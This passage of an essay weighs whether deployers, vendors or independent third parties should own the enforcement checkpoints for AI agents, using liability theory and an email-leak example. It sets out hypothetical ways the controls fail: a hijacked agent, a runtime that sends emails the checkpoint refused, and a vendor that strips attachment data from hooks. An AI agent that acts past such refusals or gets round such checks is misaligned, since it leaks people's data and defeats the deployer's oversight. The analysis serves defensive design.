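The deployer also knows things that no vendor can. Our firm knows that one of its suppliers belongs to a competitor of its largest customer, so even a delivery figure could be sensitive if shared with that supplier. The firm also issues the agent's mail credentials, so it can enforce a refusal without anyone else's cooperation.

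Some analysts want companies to use this position. Forrester's *Rules In The Agentic Shipyard* compares vendors' agents to shipping containers. The enterprise defines the fittings, and a container that doesn't lock into them stays on the dock. Usually only a large buyer can insist on that.

Waldrep (2026), in *Webhook vs Egress*, makes a more technical argument for separating duties, so that "the component being checked is not also the component enforcing the check". The agent holds its credentials but can reach the network only through a proxy, which doesn't have them, so a hijacked agent can't skip the proxy's check. Waldrep makes one such proxy, Pipelock, and so has a commercial interest in the argument, but acknowledges that a proxy misses whatever happens inside a vendor's service.

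Many deployers lack the skill to run a checkpoint well. A small firm may have nobody who can write a policy, and Google Cloud attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration. Defenders of deployer ownership can reply that the firm doesn't need a sophisticated policy engine and can start with a few simple rules on a mail server it already runs. They can add that the firm's mistakes affect only one company, rather than all of a vendor's customers.

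Maintenance is the harder problem. If a company has ten rules and five agent runtimes, it may need 50 implementations. With a common policy format, it would need only ten rules and five adapters, but it would still have to test all 50 combinations and repeat the ten tests for a runtime whenever that runtime changed. Forrester's *Enterprise Architects Must Choose* warns that if guardrails live inside individual agents or one vendor's platform, every policy change becomes a refactoring project. A company can avoid much of this work by enforcing rules in a system that all its agents use, such as the mail server, but there is no such shared system for actions inside a vendor's service.

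In our example, the firm might accidentally make an exception too broad. Its outside accountant needs customer files and uses a Gmail address, so an employee enters an exception for all of gmail.com. The supplier also uses Gmail, so the customer list leaks even though the vendor's runtime works correctly. But only this firm is affected, and it can find the error in its own settings.

A vendor with conflicting interests can't override the firm's mail server, but it can encourage employees to bypass it. It might launch its own mail connector, make it the default for new agents and advertise faster delivery. Once an employee accepts the default, the agent's emails no longer go through the firm's checkpoint. To prevent this, the firm has to control which connectors employees may switch on, and that setting is in the vendor's product.

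### The case for an independent third party

An independent company can apply one policy to agents from several vendors, and it loses nothing if a vendor's agent looks bad. Security companies often make this argument. Airia, which sells a product for this purpose, says that platforms' built-in controls "stop at the edge of that vendor's ecosystem".

The point about edges is sound even though it comes from a seller. Suppose our firm uses agents from two vendors. One agent opens the customer list and saves a summary in a shared folder, and the other emails the summary to the supplier. The first vendor's hook reports a read, and the second vendor's hook reports a send. Only a service that receives both reports can enforce the rule against sending after reading, and it must recognise that the summary came from the list. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But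 The Agent Itself?* gives a similar example, in which a company allows one message per customer per day. Five agents each obey the limit, but one customer gets five messages. A deployer could build such a service itself, but many would rather buy one.

Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* argues more broadly that governance must sit outside the systems that build and coordinate agents. It cites Airbnb, where independent guardrails halt experiments that go wrong, and JPMorgan, where a separate risk function validates the models that product teams build. These are good examples of separating a check from what it checks, but in each case one company owns both, so the examples support using a separate department at least as well as they support using a separate supplier.

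A third party that is independent of the vendor can still have commercial interests. Gartner (2025) predicted that "guardian agents", which supervise other agents, would take 10–15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes a February 2026 poll of 47 technology vendors, in which 79% of participants recognised agent control planes as a distinct product category. Many of them presumably hope to sell one. A security company profits when customers fear agents and distrust the runtime vendors' own controls, so its warnings need checking too. The usual reply is that a deployer can replace a security tool more easily than a runtime, which gives the tool's maker a reason to perform well, but this holds only if the deployer can measure the tool's performance.

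A third party is also another supplier to trust with sensitive data, and an attacker who breaks into it could read material from all its customers. The deployer can reduce these risks by running the third party's software on its own machines. Pipelock, for example, is open-source and runs as a single program, so a deployer can use it without sending its emails to Waldrep's company, but it needs staff with the skill to operate the software.

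The most awkward weakness of third-party ownership is that the third party often depends on the vendors it is meant to police. Forrester notes that another company's agent may not let outsiders inspect its plans or actions. It adds that independent vendors cannot match the integration of the largest cloud companies, which own the identity systems that many enterprises use. Buyers could treat agents that don't expose their plans as less trustworthy and restrict what they may do. Forrester thinks this would give developers a straightforward incentive to allow inspection. I expect this to work better for large buyers and for agents that have close substitutes.

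A third party that owns the checkpoint can also make an honest mistake in the email case, such as releasing an update that stops its file classifier from recognising spreadsheets exported by a popular program. The customer list then goes out, along with similar files from the third party's other clients, whichever runtimes they use. The vendor's built-in check might have caught the email, but our firm had switched it off to avoid duplicate alarms.

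A vendor that sells a rival tool could deliberately weaken the third party's control. It could remove the attachment link from the hook that outside services use, citing privacy, while its own tool kept access to the file. The third party, unable to see the attachment, would then approve an email that looks harmless. When the firm compared the two products at the next contract renewal, it would find that the vendor's tool catches more leaks. This tactic wouldn't work for email if the third party ran a gateway in front of the firm's mail server, but it would still work for files inside the vendor's service.

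### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions whenever they cost less than the accident. The test doesn't depend on blame. In the Federalist Society's *Best cost avoider*, a household affected by a factory's pollution is the best cost avoider if moving away is the cheapest solution, even though the household did nothing wrong.

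In the email example, who can most easily prevent a fault depends on the fault. Our firm can mark its customer list as confidential in a minute, whereas the vendor would have to judge every customer's files. If the runtime fails to enforce a "deny", only the vendor can repair it. If an employee asks a model only to draft the reply, the employee can prevent the leak by reading the draft. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts that short causal chain with an agent that completes a task without further human input. Such an agent removes the chance to check the draft, which leaves prevention to whoever built or configured the agent.

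The test can fail in practice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fault in the runtime gives each of the vendor's 1,000 customers a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a leak that costs two million euros. The vendor can then expect one leak a year among them.

| | Cost of acting | Expected loss to that party if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor repairs the runtime | €200,000 | €50,000 a year, if contracts cap its liability at one year's fees of €50,000 |
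| One firm adds its own gateway | €10,000 a year | €2,000 a year |

The repair costs 200 euros per customer and prevents an expected loss of two million euros a year. On these figures, though, the vendor saves money in the first year by not making the repair, and no single firm has a financial reason to build a gateway. The liability cap would have to exceed 200,000 euros, or four years' fees, for the repair to be worthwhile to the vendor within a year. Concern for its reputation might also be enough to persuade the vendor. Changing who pays for the leak would be cheaper here than changing who owns the checkpoint, but a company that could lose more than ten million euros from one leak should still build the gateway.

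The calculation also assumes that someone knows the numbers. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, therefore asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Segal (2026) builds on that idea for AI in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, arguing that the person closest to the harm, such as a doctor or loan officer, often looks like the cheapest avoider but has no control over the system behind it. Segal would instead concentrate liability on the party that can observe and govern the risk across all users.

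The vendor seems to be the right owner when a hook is faulty. But although the vendor can estimate how often its runtime fails, it is the deploying firm that knows how much a leaked customer list would cost. Neither can make a good decision unless the vendor publishes its failure rates or the firm can buy protection that matches its loss.

Herbosch would also hold users responsible when they understand a risk and accept it, in proportion to their ability to make an informed choice. On that view, our firm should be responsible for leaving a documented fail-open setting in place, but not for a bug the vendor never disclosed.

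Compensation also has limits, especially when nobody can put a fair price on the harm, as with a leaked list of patients. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish a right that others may take only with the owner's consent from one that they may infringe if they pay damages. A contract with the vendor gives the firm the second, weaker kind of protection, because the firm claims its money after the email has left. A mail server under the firm's control can block the email, which is close to the first kind.

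### Who gains from weak enforcement?

The vendor gains from weak enforcement if its agent finishes more tasks. The deployer can gain too, because its employees get their answers sooner and part of the harm from a leak falls on the people whose details were on the list. Ownership by the deployer therefore protects those people only to the extent that harm to them also costs the deployer money, through fines, claims or lost business.

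A third party has mixed incentives. It loses customers if a leak exposes its failure or if its false alarms keep interrupting customers' work. It benefits if the vendors' own checks stay weak enough that customers still need its product. It may also prefer to block many trivial actions, since a high number of blocks looks impressive on a dashboard and customers can't easily count the serious leaks it misses.

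The people on the customer list gain nothing from weak enforcement and don't own any of the checkpoints. That gives a regulator or auditor a reason to examine the checkpoint, whoever owns it, rather than treat the deployer as representing the people its agent can harm.

### Splitting the work

Each party is good at something different, so they could divide the work. The deployer would make each decision, possibly with a tool it buys, the vendor would carry it out, and an independent party would verify that the vendor did so. An open standard would define the messages between them, as Microsoft's Agent Control Specification already partly does.

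The arrangement removes one conflict of interest, because the vendor no longer certifies its own compliance. But the vendor still benefits from few refusals, and a verifier it paid would have the same conflict as an auditor paid by the company it audits. It would be better for the deployer, or a group of deployers, to pay for checks on the vendor. Someone other than the deployer should choose the verifier for checks on whether the deployer followed its own rules.

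Responsibility becomes blurred if the three parties share a general duty to keep the agent safe, because each can then blame the others. It stays fairly clear if the records show what happened at each step:

| Did the request contain the right facts? | Was the verdict right? | Did the runtime obey? | Who answers for the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Right for the facts given | Yes | Vendor |
| Yes | No | Yes | Deployer, which may have a claim against its tool maker |
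| Yes | Yes | No | Vendor |
| No record | No record | No record | Vendor, if it skipped the request; verifier too, if it failed to report the gap |

In our email example, an honest mistake might be an update that drops the attachment from the request, so the firm's service approves the message without seeing the attachment. A vendor with conflicting interests might instead send some emails that the service refused, to keep its completion rate high. The verifier can detect either failure from the mail server's records, but only after the customer list has been sent.

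Dividing one checkpoint among several parties doesn't make it stronger. Suppose the vendor supplies the right facts 99% of the time, the deployer's service returns the right verdict 99% of the time, and the runtime enforces it 99% of the time. If failures are independent, all three steps work in only about 97% of cases (0.99³). Adding a second checkpoint at the firm's mail server that misses 1% of forbidden emails would cut the failure rate from about 3% to 0.03%, again assuming independence. Waldrep reports that most serious deployments end up using both hooks and a network proxy.

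A firm that withdraws an agent's access to a tool needs to send a message that every runtime can read and apply, but Forrester found no standard for such messages. It also found no mature way to carry an agent's identity and permissions between systems. Companies therefore build each connection by hand, and Forrester says integration between the existing standards is "nobody's job yet". In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards, including identity and security.

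Control of the standard also matters. Microsoft wrote the Agent Control Specification and sells runtimes and security tools. Selling those products may have helped it write a practical specification, but its rivals have reason to want a say in later versions. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now governs it. Moving the Agent Control Specification to a similar foundation could stop one vendor from changing the format to suit its own tools.
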